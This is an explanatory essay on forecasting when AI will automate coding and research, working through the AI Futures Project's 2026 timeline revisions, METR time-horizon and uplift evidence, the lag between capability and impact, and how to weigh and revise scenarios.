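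Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published a more detailed forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, around the end of 2025. It simulates many possible futures from a forecaster's estimates of quantities such as growth in compute. One of its main outputs is the arrival date of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

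In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder needed, at 80% success, from three working years to one.

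A rough calculation separates the effects of the two changes. In April 2026, the best horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching a horizon of three working years takes 66 months. A four-month doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year cuts it to 42. The faster rate therefore saves about 18 months, and the lower requirement about 6. Forty-two months from April 2026 is October 2029, which is still more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The rest of the difference has to come from growth speeding up along the way.

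Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that the level for an automated coder was 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

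| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range from a METR study that probably underestimated it | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

These inputs are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge such things badly. Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much. That is fair, but the bias could easily grow among staff who hear every month that AI is transforming their work.

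The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model from Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI good enough to replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

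Extrapolating the growth in self-reported uplift gave a forecast of mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Discarding every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up left a median forecast of February 2027.

That last result is the least reliable. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the runs that match it are unusual and may match for the wrong reasons. The forecast became slower when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

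The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several rely on figures from Anthropic, and METR's assessment influenced the authors most. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, this is within the range that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected for 2026. At the low end of METR's range, the model's August forecast would hardly need to change.

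Naam objects to the whole approach because it starts from benchmarks. In his comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's records of everyday use. That gap is a serious problem for any forecast that infers automated research directly from a horizon. It matters less for forecasts based on uplift, because uplift can rise even if AI handles only short pieces of each project.

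Forecasters have already been surprised in the other direction, because research seems to have sped up at a shorter horizon than expected. *METR Time Horizons* guessed in early 2026 that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research once its horizon reached about six months. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled when the best public models still had a horizon of 27 hours, though the company's unreleased models were probably better.

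### From capability to impact

A long horizon on software tasks does not imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share METR's chart to suggest that it does. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because METR's tasks are much tidier than most work.

Tests on ordinary work support the warning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index. But models are also improving at judgement. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on METR's test-design task, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

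Even a capable system takes time to have an effect, because companies have to buy it, connect it to their systems and learn when to trust it. If this takes L years, the chance of an impact within T years is the chance of the capability arriving within T − L years. In the invented case with a growing rate, a two-year lag cuts the five-year chance from 74% to 41%. At a constant rate, the chance falls from 39% to 26%. The lag lowers the chance more when the rate is growing because, in that case, about 60% of the expected events fall in the last two years.

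The lag between capability and impact varies widely. Software that people can use at once spreads quickly. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Factories and power stations take years to build. The 2025 pilot's participants disagreed far more about impact than about capability. For every extreme event they considered, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap.

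### Mixing scenarios and revising them

A forecaster can start from the current trend, list the ways it might change, and give each a probability. The table does this, with invented probabilities, for the date when the best public model's horizon reaches one working year at 50% success. Getting there from 27 hours in November 2026 takes 6.2 doublings.

| Scenario | Doubling time | Date reached | Probability |
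|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research further | 2 months | December 2027 | 20% |
| Current rate continues | 3.6 months | Autumn 2028 | 45% |
| Growth returns to its older rate | 7 months | Mid-2030 | 25% |
| Shortages or regulation stop growth first | – | Not by the end of 2031 | 10% |

The chance is 20% by the end of 2027, 65% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. The median matches the one from simple trend extrapolation, but the range is much wider and includes the possibility of a halt. A more careful version would spread each scenario over several months, since neither the starting point nor the rates are exact.

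A detailed story about one scenario doesn't replace a forecast of the full range. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely scenario in the table also has less than an even chance.

The probabilities need revising as evidence arrives, preferably on fixed dates. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) revised his forecasts in the month GPT-5 came out. He had hoped to learn whether progress would be very fast that year, and concluded it had been only somewhat faster than usual. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days. One reader asked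 whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap model rather than the best one it could build.

At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes would have grown to about 15.5 hours by the time METR reported 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the forecast was not badly wrong, but Greenblatt's cut now looks like a mistake. A fixed schedule for revisions would have made him weigh GPT-5 alongside several other models and made it harder to revise only after a dramatic event, though it would not have shown him what was coming.

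The AI Futures Project announced quarterly revisions in April, though the August one was late and METR's report prompted November's. All three moved the forecasts earlier. If a forecaster's revisions keep moving in the same direction, each one is probably too small, because a good forecast already includes any change its maker can see coming, but three revisions are too few to show this pattern. In July, the AI Futures Project also raised its estimate of the pace of progress from 65% of what *AI 2027* had predicted to about 75%.
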